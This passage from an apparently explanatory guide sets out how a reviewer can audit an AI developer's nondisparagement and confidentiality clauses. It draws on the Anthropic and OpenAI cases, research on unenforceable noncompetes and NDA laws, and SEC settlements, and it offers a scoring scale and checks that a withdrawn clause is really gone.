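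Habryka's claim puzzled some people at Anthropic. One employee had reread their contract a few days earlier and found no nondisparagement terms. Someone who had left in June 2023 had not been bound by such an agreement or offered one. Both accounts were compatible with Habryka's claim. Within days, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish explained that the company had included nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity. People who resigned without severance would therefore have had no such agreement to sign.

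McCandlish's statement also said that Anthropic had been removing nondisparagement terms from its standard agreements since June 1. It said that anyone who had signed an agreement with these terms was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024, Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that any nondisparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed.

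The statement was less candid about the secrecy. It expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" on whether signers could mention them, but a former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then wrote, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement," and repeated that everyone could now talk about having signed. Habryka asked for a plain confirmation that such agreements had existed. McCandlish may not have known the wording of every agreement, as the former employee suggested. A reviewer with access to the files could have settled the point by reading one signed copy.

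Anthropic's public promise covered only safety concerns, and the company said it would keep honoring mutual agreements. But the same former employee reported that Anthropic had released them from the whole obligation. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had released others too.

A start-up founder defended Anthropic in the discussion by pointing out that both clauses were standard and appeared in two severance templates the founder had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm. Anyone who wanted to stay free to criticize could decline a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned. This is fairly distinguished from OpenAI's case, where refusing put people's savings at risk. The distinction is a much weaker justification for the secrecy, which kept the public from knowing that a former employee had been paid to stay silent.

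Reviewers are less likely to miss such a clause if they sort exits by country and by how the person left. Someone who checked only American employment contracts and a dozen ordinary resignations at Anthropic in early 2024 could have missed it.

### Interviewing people who left

The reviewer should choose whom to interview from the full list of leavers and contact them directly, because a company asked to suggest names will naturally think of people who left happily. People who refused to sign are especially useful to interview, because they can describe what the company did next and, like Daniel Kokotajlo, are less likely to be bound to silence.

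An interview should begin with an open request, such as "Tell me what happened after you gave notice." If the reviewer starts by asking whether anyone threatened the person's equity, a vague memory may harden into a threat. Later questions can be more specific:

- What did you think would happen if you didn't sign?
- Did you ask for more time or for a change, and what was the answer?
- Did anyone mention your shares, a reference or your visa?
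- Is there anything about safety that you decided not to say afterward?

The last question matters most, and the reviewer cannot answer it from documents. For the others, messages written at the time are better evidence than memories from four years later, so the reviewer should ask to see any that the person kept. If the former employee agrees, it is also fair to let the personnel officer who handled their exit respond to their account.

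Many people will not answer. Suppose the reviewer writes to 60 leavers of the invented developer, and 24 agree to talk, of whom six describe a threat. That is a quarter of those interviewed, but the share of all 60 could be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of the other 36 received a threat, to 70 percent, if all of them did. The reviewer should therefore report six accounts out of 24 interviews, not a percentage for all leavers.

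The files can show whether people who had signed the old nondisparagement clause were less likely to answer. For example, if 40 of the 60 had signed it and 12 of them answered, their response rate would be 30 percent. If 12 of the 20 who had not signed it answered, theirs would be 60 percent. That difference would suggest that the clause was still keeping people quiet, but it could have other causes. The company may have offered severance mainly to people it dismissed, and they may not want to relive the dismissal.

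Those who do answer may be unusually critical of the company or unusually favorable to it, because people with a grievance have a reason to talk, and so do people who still have friends and shares there. An open call for volunteers makes this worse. When a participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether anyone from Anthropic would deny being under a secret agreement, the replies came from people who were free to answer. The best check is to use emails to reconstruct how the people who stay silent left, because the emails exist whether or not anyone wants to discuss them.

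### A written waiver from the company

A former employee who has promised never to criticize the company, or never to reveal her agreement, could break that promise by answering the reviewer's first question. The company can remove this risk in writing. The invented developer might send this letter:

> You may speak to the reviewer about anything connected with your employment or departure, and give the reviewer copies of your agreements and messages. The Company and its affiliates will not treat this as a breach of any agreement, and will not reduce, repurchase or restrict your equity or any payment because of it. The Company will not ask the reviewer who took part. The Company may not withdraw this permission for anything you said or gave the reviewer while it was in force.

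The letter mentions affiliates because a separate holding company may control the shares. Someone with authority to bind each entity should sign it. The company should send the letter to all 600 former employees, including those the reviewer does not plan to contact, so that receiving it does not single anyone out. The letter should go out before the first interview invitation, because a person who has already declined out of fear may not open a second message.

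A waiver covers only what the company could enforce. If a settlement also promises silence to a manager whom the worker accused, the manager would have to agree to the waiver too. The letter does not free anyone to speak in public. Some recipients will distrust it because it comes from the company that silenced them. The reviewer can suggest that they show it to their own lawyer, and the company can offer to pay for an hour of the lawyer's time without asking for a name on the bill.

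If the company refuses to sign a waiver, the reviewer should report the refusal next to the number of people who declined to talk. A company that says it never enforces its clauses gives up very little by waiving them.

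## Judging how serious a clause is

Google has a lifetime ban on criticism that it says it does not enforce against former employees, and British law makes part of that ban void. A reviewer who finds such a clause must decide whether it still does harm. Economists have studied a similar problem with the *noncompete clause*, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. These clauses have had no legal force in California since 1872, yet in a 2017 survey, 29 percent of firms there said they used them for every worker. Researchers can therefore observe how people behave under a promise that no court would enforce.

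### What workers do about void clauses

Starr, Prescott and Bishara's *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), which used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 people in the American labor force, found that workers with noncompetes were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that workers cited the clause as a factor in turning down about 40 percent of the offers they received from competitors.

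Workers' beliefs about enforcement predicted these refusals much better than the law did. Workers who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to say it had led them to turn down an offer. Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the employer had reminded the worker about the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-percentage-point increase in refusals.

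These are correlations, and employers may send reminders mainly to people who already seem likely to leave. A noncompete is also a convenient explanation for refusing a job. About two-thirds of people who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected a decision about changing jobs.

According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that about 75 percent of employees in states that enforce noncompetes correctly thought the clauses were enforceable. In the other states, about 70 percent wrongly thought so. When the researchers told people the law, those with void clauses became more open to working for a competitor. But some still hesitated because they feared a lawsuit, felt they should keep their word or worried about their reputation, as *Noncompete Clauses* (Starr, 2023) explains. A company that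 tells its staff a clause is void therefore removes only part of the deterrent.

Some employers seem to benefit from the confusion. Starr reports that firms in states that do not enforce noncompetes were twice as likely to remind workers about the clause after a competitor made those workers an offer. A company may also keep using a clause after losing in court. One security firm kept using a noncompete with a $100,000 penalty for its guards after a Michigan court refused to enforce it in 2019.

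The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr. They worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied whether the contract included a noncompete. Removing the noncompete increased movement between the competing firms by 36 to 52 percent. Many workers seemed not to know about the clause until a firm contacted them after the job had ended. A clause may therefore have little effect until somebody mentions it, so a reviewer should look for letters that remind departing employees of their "continuing obligations".

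### What people disclosed after states narrowed NDAs

Changing jobs is different from reporting a danger, so restrictions on NDAs offer a closer comparison. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied what workers then wrote on Glassdoor, a site for anonymous reviews of employers.

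According to the Upjohn Institute's summary, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), average ratings fell by about 6 percent, mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, and reviewers wrote about 8 percent more about their employers' faults but no more about their strengths. Reviewers also became less likely to conceal details about their identity. Negative information increased most in industries where NDAs were more common, which suggests that the agreements had been suppressing it. But the same laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so NDAs may account for only part of the change.

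Other studies have found similar effects beyond Glassdoor. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that press coverage of companies increased and became more negative after states passed laws weakening NDAs about misconduct. Articles about legal issues were among the main causes. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety improved after such laws. If that holds up, the laws changed how companies behaved as well as what people said about them. But these studies probably rely on overlapping groups of states, and the pandemic began soon after the first laws and affected workplaces differently from state to state.

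Evidence about whistleblowing itself is much thinner. The GAO report mentioned earlier found that sweeping NDAs deter reporting, but did not measure by how much. A January 2022 draft by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr found a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies after the three states changed their laws, but the abstract of the published paper does not mention that result. According to the law firm Littler, the order against the investment firm D. E. Shaw, unlike other recent orders under the SEC's rule, identified at least one former employee whom D. E. Shaw's agreements had discouraged from contacting SEC staff.

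A reviewer could not detect an effect of this size at a single company. If better contracts increased reports by 24 percent, the hypothetical developer's hotline would receive about two and a half reports a year instead of two.

### How far the findings apply to AI researchers

Most people in these studies earn far less than an AI researcher, and few have a lawyer or a large stake in their employer. But highly educated workers also seem to take their contracts seriously. In the 2014 survey, 41 percent of signers with more than a bachelor's degree said a noncompete had influenced at least one job decision, compared with about 30 percent of all signers. The most educated were also more likely to have stayed in a job because they feared a lawsuit. They may have been right to worry, since an employer has more reason to sue an engineer than a cashier. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*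 (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) reports that only 10 percent of signers negotiated their noncompete.

A lawyer can tell a researcher that a clause is void, but can't promise that the company won't sue. Many of the clauses that worry AI researchers are also less clear-cut than a California noncompete. For example, whether an engineer in London may tell a newspaper about weak safeguards depends partly on whether a tribunal would find that reasonable.

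The noncompete and Glassdoor studies did not test threats to vested equity. A company with broad power over an employee's shares can use it without going to court, so knowing the law reassures the employee less. The deterrent is probably stronger than anything these studies measured for someone with most of her savings in those shares. A researcher who has already sold several million dollars' worth may be harder to frighten than the average worker, because she can pay for her own defense.

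Motives also differ. Someone who breaks a noncompete usually gets a better job, but Ruth, the invented safety engineer, would gain nothing by reporting, so a weaker threat might stop her. But an engineer who thinks a model could kill people may speak regardless of what she has signed. A Glassdoor review is also quick and anonymous, while a useful report about a model often contains details that could identify its author because only a few people know them. The findings probably hold in the same direction for AI researchers, but the percentages do not carry over.

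### Employers' reasons for secrecy

*Confidentiality and Whistleblowing* acknowledges that confidentiality protects intellectual property and helps a company compete. An AI developer has stronger reasons for confidentiality than most companies, because someone who steals a model's weights gets the product itself. A reviewer should ask what each restriction protects and whether a narrower one would be enough.

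| Employer's reason | Narrower clause | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A ban on revealing defined secrets, except in confidence to agencies, legislators and lawyers | The public may not understand a danger without the secret |
| Model security | A ban on copying weights or passwords | An agency may need access to the model to confirm a report |
| Flaws that attackers could exploit | A short, fixed delay before publishing technical details | The company may leave the flaw unfixed |
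| Customer privacy | A duty to remove names from evidence | A customer's conversation with the model may be the only proof |
| Orderly settlements | Secrecy about the amount and, if the worker wishes, her identity | The company may pay less if the facts can come out |
| Unfair criticism | None, because defamation law covers false statements | The company can't stop criticism that is true |

The second and third rows contain the hardest cases. If Ruth published the trick that defeats a model's safeguards, attackers could use it the same day. A company can reasonably forbid that, but this risk does not justify stopping her from telling an agency about the trick or telling the public that the safeguards are weak.

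Preventing unfair criticism is a much weaker reason for an NDA because, as the Financial Times column *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) pointed out, employers can already sue for defamation. Fortune (2020) published a proposal to void only the part of an NDA that silences people about discrimination and harassment, leaving its protection of trade secrets in place. The same approach would work for most safety concerns.

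Some evidence suggests that employers can manage with narrower clauses. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that secrets leaked when the finance firms dropped their noncompetes, although every contract still had an NDA. Washington State voided noncompetes for workers earning less than $100,000. A firm could have kept the clause enforceable for someone on $99,000 by giving a small raise, but Starr reports no sign in the data that firms did so. Lawyers in the state said companies rarely needed to go to court and had other ways to protect themselves. But freelance recruiters know nothing as valuable as model weights, so these findings do not support relaxing the rules on weights.

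### Five questions for scoring a clause

A reviewer who finds thirty faulty clauses needs to tell the company which to fix first. The scale below gives each clause up to three points on each of five questions. The percentages are of the invented developer's 4,600 current and former staff.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which audience does it close? | None, and reporting costs nothing | None, but reporting costs money | One of the three | Two or three |
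| How many people does it bind? | Nobody | Under 5 percent, none in safety work | 5 to 50 percent, or anyone in safety work | Over half |
| What could they lose? | Nothing | A possible gain | Pay or severance | Most of their savings |
| Has the company used it? | No, and it has given up the right in writing | No known use | Yes, but not against a known critic | Yes, or it has threatened a critic |
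| Do people know their rights? | Yes, as interviews confirm | The company has told them plainly | They would have to research the law | The documents mislead them or leave the answer to the company |

An unused clause gets one point because research on void noncompetes shows that a promise can affect people even if nobody sues. The company can reduce the score to zero by waiving the clause in writing.

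Suppose the invented developer has three faulty clauses. The first is an award waiver in 148 exit agreements, the same number as at Foot Locker, and three of the signers worked on safety. The second is a lifetime ban on public criticism that binds 900 London employees, though the company has never enforced it. The third lets the company buy back anyone's vested shares at its discretion and at a price it sets. The company has used this right on 20 former employees, none of them known critics.

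| Question | Award waiver | Lifetime ban | Repurchase right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience closed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| People bound | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Possible loss | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Use | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge of rights | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The ban scores three for possible loss because a lawsuit in England could cost someone her savings. The repurchase right scores three for knowledge because the plan doesn't list the grounds for using it, so even a lawyer couldn't tell Omar, the invented former engineer, whether an article would put his shares at risk.

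The repurchase right is the strongest deterrent to reporting, but it is probably lawful as written, so a company that fixed only its legal violations would leave it in place. The award waiver ranks last as a deterrent, although it is the clause most likely to bring a penalty from the SEC.

Reasonable reviewers would dispute some of these scores. They might argue that repurchase rights are common at private companies and that few employees think about them. The experiment with recruiters partly supports this, because people can't fear a clause they don't know about. But an engineer with $1.5 million in shares has more reason to read her equity papers than a freelancer has to read a short contract. Interviews with former employees would help settle this.

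The award waiver could also deserve a higher score. Awards can be worth millions, and a reviewer who thinks they are the main reason people go to the SEC might give the waiver three points for possible loss. At an AI developer, though, many safety concerns have nothing to do with securities law, so reporting them could never earn an award. Another reviewer might score the lifetime ban at zero for use if the company had promised in writing not to enforce it. Whether that is right depends on whom the promise covers and whether the company can withdraw it. With both changes, the waiver and the ban would each score nine.

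Adding up the points is questionable because there is no reason to think a point for audience matters exactly as much as a point for money. For example, the six gag clauses from the sampling example bind only six people and might total nine points, fewer than the repurchase right, yet they forbid those people to report a danger to anyone outside the company. A reviewer should put any clause that completely bars reports to public authorities at the top of the list, whatever its total. For the other clauses, the total is a rough guide to which to fix first, and the reviewer should publish the five answers beside it.

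### Wording the finding

"The Company illegally silences its London staff" makes a claim about the law, a claim about what employees do and, by implication, a claim about what the company intended. The reviewer may be able to prove only one of them. A better finding on the invented lifetime ban would separate them:

> Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act makes this clause void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, but sets no penalty for including it. The clause binds 900 people. Five of the 20 London leavers we interviewed said they had withheld public criticism because of it, and we do not know how many others did. The clause does not mention protected disclosures and has no end date. We found no evidence of why the Company chose this wording.

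The reviewer should state whose view the legal entry gives. For the award waiver, the reviewer can write that the SEC has treated nearly identical wording as a violation, which is more accurate than saying the company broke the law. For the repurchase right, the entry might be "probably lawful as written, but using it to punish a protected report could be unlawful".

In the deterrence entry, "deterred" is accurate only if someone has described being deterred. If the reviewer has only read the clause, the evidence supports "could deter" at most. A reviewer who hasn't asked anyone should not write "we found no evidence of deterrence", because a board would probably take that as good news.

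The drafting entry covers faults that may have no legal consequence, such as a carve-out that doesn't apply to a restriction in another section. It should not suggest a motive unless the files contain evidence of one. Whoever has to approve the correction can do so more easily if the finding doesn't accuse them of a cover-up.

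## Checking that a harmful clause has been withdrawn

A company that agrees to correct a clause can do so in several ways, some of which don't change any contract. The table lists five steps, from weakest to strongest, that the hypothetical developer could take after deciding to drop the nondisparagement clause from its old exit agreements.

| Repair | What it leaves in place | Could later managers reverse it? |
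|---|---|---|
| Public statement of regret | The template and every signed copy | Yes, with another statement |
| Written promise not to enforce the clause | The clause, which a worried person will still find in her files | Often, after giving notice |
| New template | The clause for everyone who signed the old form | Yes, for people who leave later |
| Written release of everyone who signed | The company's power over their shares | Not without their consent, if the release is legally binding |
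| Amended equity papers | Informal pressure, such as a poor reference | Only with holders' consent, if the amendment requires it |

The company needs all of the last three because each solves a different problem. Google changed its contracts for new hires, which did nothing for people who had signed the old ones. A release frees those people, but it doesn't help someone who resigns next month and receives the old form. And a former employee who is free to criticize the company may still keep quiet if it can buy back her shares at any time.

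Whether a release is binding depends partly on where the employee worked. Under California's Civil Code, a written release ends an obligation even if the employee gives nothing in return. English law generally requires either something in return or a *deed*, a document that the company signs with extra formality. An email from the personnel department may therefore release an engineer in San Francisco but not her colleague in London.

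### OpenAI's release memo

On May 23, 2024, six days after Vox first reported on its exit papers, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told them that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also notified current staff. In a public statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI promised to remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". These steps covered every repair in the table except amending the equity papers.

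Not everyone received the same release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that appeared about a week later, drew replies from several recipients. In one email, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". It told someone who had worked there in 2017 that it was "releasing" them from any nondisparagement and nonsolicitation provisions. (A *nonsolicitation* provision typically bars someone from recruiting former colleagues or pursuing the company's customers.)

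"Releasing" someone from a promise is stronger than saying the company doesn't intend to enforce it, because a company can change its intentions. But that email covered only two of the promises in the agreement, and not the promise to keep the agreement secret. The recipient couldn't announce the release without revealing that the agreement existed, so they asked the personnel department for permission, which it gave. Other people in the same position may have said nothing.

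In the replies to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee who had moved to METR pointed out that the exit agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both parties, so the legal status of an email from OpenAI alone was unclear. OpenAI would have had great difficulty suing anyone after sending such an email, but it could have removed the doubt by sending a signed release for the recipient to countersign.

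The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, but only five had publicly reported being released. It said OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. It proposed that anyone free to speak should say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

Piper of Vox replied that she was confident the release was widespread. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and they had nothing obvious in common that would explain special treatment. Her evidence is better than the count of five, because most people have little reason to announce that they may now criticize a former employer, but people who talk to reporters may not be typical of those who left.

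Piper also found that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, although OpenAI released those who asked. At Anthropic, McCandlish similarly invited anyone with concerns about an old agreement to email the personnel department. Releasing people only on request forces those most nervous about the company to identify themselves to it.

Outsiders could not tell how many people the mutual exception covered. Piper said it included OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, guessed there were few others. If so, the exception was small, but it covered some of the people best able to judge OpenAI's safety work.

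### What OpenAI told Congress

On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Sam Altman asking him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements, and to commit to removing other terms that could penalize critics, such as the power to exclude them from tender offers. OpenAI replied on July 31 that it would not enforce the agreements except in specific cases where they were mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). On tender offers, it repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, which did not answer the question. It could easily have given a better answer, since it had told staff in June that former employees could take part equally.

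The company's public statements the next day went further than its letter. Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had voided the provisions in May for "all current and former employees", with no mention of the mutual exception. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also voided the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity. Voiding those provisions is a much stronger repair than promising not to use them, because it requires changing the holding company's agreement. The company would also have to address that agreement's separate power to buy people out, which a ban on cancelling units does not affect.

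A reviewer would want to see the signed amendment. When Grassley wrote to Altman on August 1, his staff had requested records twice and OpenAI had not provided them. A week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) asked for the May message, OpenAI's July follow-up, and the updated documents. They also asked which document would govern if the employee handbook conflicted with an employment agreement. A reviewer should ask any developer for the same things.

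### Corrections in SEC settlements

The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI asked the agency to review the company's corrections as well as its old agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports on their letter. The SEC has made such corrections part of the settlement in several other cases.

The SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016), about a building products distributor, has the most detailed terms. BlueLinx revised all its severance agreements in June 2013, nearly two years after Rule 21F-17 took effect, and made them worse by adding an award waiver. About 160 people signed the revised terms. A recent revision date on a template is therefore not evidence that it complies.

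BlueLinx agreed to three steps:

- It would put a paragraph written into the order in every severance agreement, and in every other employee agreement that restricts confidential information. Under this paragraph, employees may communicate with any federal, state or local agency and give it documents, without notice to the company, and may keep any award.
- Within 60 days, it would make reasonable efforts to contact the former employees who had signed since August 2011. It would send them a link to the order and tell them that they could talk to the SEC and accept an award.
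- It would certify in writing that it had done both, with a narrative and supporting exhibits, and give the SEC's staff further evidence on reasonable request.

KBR had accepted similar terms a year earlier for employees in the United States who had signed its secrecy statement, and had to send them a copy of the order (SEC). Sending the order is a good idea whenever a correction follows an outside finding, because recipients can read what was wrong with the clause as well as the company's account of it. KBR's chief executive, Bradie, also made a broader statement than the order required, telling employees in *Update on SEC Confidentiality Agreement* that anyone who had signed a confidentiality agreement with KBR "in any form and for any reason" could report possible violations of federal law to the government.

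Neither order set a minimum number of signers that the company had to reach. A company could make reasonable efforts, fail to find half of the signers and still certify that it had complied. The companies also did not have to check whether recipients understood the notice.

Some companies wrote to former employees before settling. CBRE revised all its American releases within about a month of learning of the investigation, began reviewing about 300 templates in 54 countries, and notified more than 800 former employees, according to The Texas Lawbook. Monolith also sent notices, and the SEC took them into account when setting the company's penalty. But the Foot Locker order does not require the company to notify the 148 people who signed its award waiver (SEC). Unless Foot Locker wrote to them anyway, some may still believe they can't accept an award.

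A one-time notice misses everyone hired afterward, so a company that relies on one has to repeat it until it has replaced the contracts. In 2017, D. E. Shaw emailed all its employees that no policy or agreement stopped them from reporting possible violations to regulators, and it had them acknowledge similar language in its policies every year (SEC). But it did not correct its employment agreements until 2019 or its exit releases until 2023, after the investigation had begun. Between 2011 and 2023, about 400 departing employees signed releases stating that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, sometimes with millions of dollars at stake (SEC). People who joined after the 2017 email never received it, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that D. E. Shaw later tried to send them letters.

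### Six checks

A reviewer can verify a correction in six steps:

1. Confirm that nobody can still issue the old template from any system.
2. Match the release letters to the list of people who signed the clause.
3. Check that each letter arrived.
4. Read the papers of people who left after the correction.
5. Ask recipients what they now think they may say.
6. Repeat the checks after six to twelve months.

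Old templates can remain in the e-signature service, a personnel officer's own folder, a foreign subsidiary or an outside law firm's files. The reviewer can ask whoever manages each to prepare exit papers for an imaginary employee, then compare the result with the approved text. This works better than asking whether they deleted the old template, because they may not know they have a copy. The company should keep one locked copy as a record of what people signed.

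**Letters.** The reviewer should match letters to signers person by person, and also read every version of the letter. The invented developer could use this wording, signed as a deed for its London staff:

> The Company and its affiliates permanently release you from every promise not to criticize them, in any document you have signed. You may tell anyone that the promise existed and show them the document. We will not cancel, repurchase or restrict your equity because you criticize us. This release binds our successors. You do not need to sign or return anything. You must still protect trade secrets.

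The second sentence avoids the problem that the former OpenAI employee had with the secrecy promise. If the old agreement requires both parties to sign any change, the company can include a signature line for the recipient, but it should treat the release as effective even if the recipient doesn't return a signed copy.

Even if an email withdrawing the clause doesn't bounce, it may have gone to a spam folder or an address that the person no longer uses. The reviewer can telephone 20 people, chosen at random from those the company recorded as having received the email, and ask whether they saw it. If four of them never did, the delivery figures are unreliable and the company should try to reach everyone another way.

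Over five years, 600 people have left the hypothetical developer, an average of 60 every six months, so the reviewer can read all 60 sets of new exit papers, including the covering emails, instead of sampling them. They should also check whether the company has moved the old restriction elsewhere, for example by widening the definition of confidential information to include opinions about its safety work.

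The reviewer can check whether recipients understood the withdrawal letter by asking them, "What may you say in public about the company?" Suppose 40 of them answer: 26 know they may criticize it, nine think they need permission, and five don't remember the letter. The company has legally released all 40, but 14 of them would probably behave as if it hadn't. It should rewrite the letter in plainer language and send it again.

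The answers may also show that a different restriction matters more. The former OpenAI employee at METR wrote that the nondisparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information, because confidentiality agreements already covered anything people had seen inside the company. If most recipients give a similar answer, the company has removed the less important restriction, and the reviewer should go back to the carve-out in the confidentiality agreement.

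The check may need repeating because a withdrawn clause can return by accident. The company may buy a start-up with its own exit forms, hire a law firm that supplies a standard template, or amend its equity plan before a share sale. The second check can be much smaller than the first, covering the templates, agreements with employees who have left since the first check, any changes to the equity papers, and the people the first letters did not reach.

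### Counting who has been released

Suppose 540 of the hypothetical developer's 600 former employees signed the nondisparagement clause. The company excludes 30 of them because their agreements are mutual, and writes to the other 510.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Signed the clause | 540 |
| Excluded as mutual | 30 |
| Letters sent | 510 |
| Letters not delivered | 41 |
| Released and informed | 469 |

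The company has released and informed 469 of the 540 signers, or 87 percent. It excluded 30 of the other 71, and its letters to the remaining 41 did not arrive.

The company could truthfully report that it sent letters to 100 percent of the people with standard agreements, or that 92 percent of those letters arrived. Both figures are higher than the 87 percent of signers it released and informed, and both leave out the 30 mutual agreements. The true share could also be lower than 87 percent. If the 17 people whose exit packets were missing earlier had signed the clause too, there would be 557 signers, and the company would have released and informed 84 percent of them.

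The average can also be higher than the rate among the people who matter most, those who worked on safety. If 50 of the 540 worked on safety, and 15 of them have mutual agreements and another five did not receive their letters, the company would have released and informed only 30 of the 50, or 60 percent.

### What to do about the other 71

The 41 people whose letters did not arrive are the easier group to deal with. The company can release everyone on the list as soon as it signs, so that a wrong address does not leave anyone bound. These 41 would then be free to speak but would not know it, so the company would still have to tell them. The equity administrator may have newer addresses than the personnel department, since shareholders need tax forms and notices of share sales. If a second attempt reaches 25 of the 41, the number released and informed rises to 494, or 91 percent.

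To reach the last 16 former employees, the company can publish the full text of the release on its website, where they can read it without contacting anyone. It can also ask current staff to mention the page to former colleagues. It shouldn't publish the names of the 16, because that would reveal who had signed.

The 30 mutual agreements are harder to assess because the company made promises too. The reviewer should first check that they really are mutual, since the company may have promised very little in return.

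Even if the company made a real promise not to criticize a former employee, it can release her from her promise not to criticize it. It needs her consent only to end its own promise. The company may reasonably object that she could then criticize it while it had to stay silent. That objection has some force in a personal dispute, where both sides may have given something up to end the conflict. It has much less force when she wants to warn people about a dangerous model, because the company can discuss the model's safety without criticizing her.

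The invented developer could therefore immediately free all 30 former employees to raise safety concerns and to tell anyone that the agreement exists. It could then let each of them choose whether to keep the rest of the agreement or end it for both sides. Some will prefer to keep it, perhaps because they don't want the company to discuss why they left. The reviewer should count those people separately, as partly released by choice, and report how many of them worked on safety.
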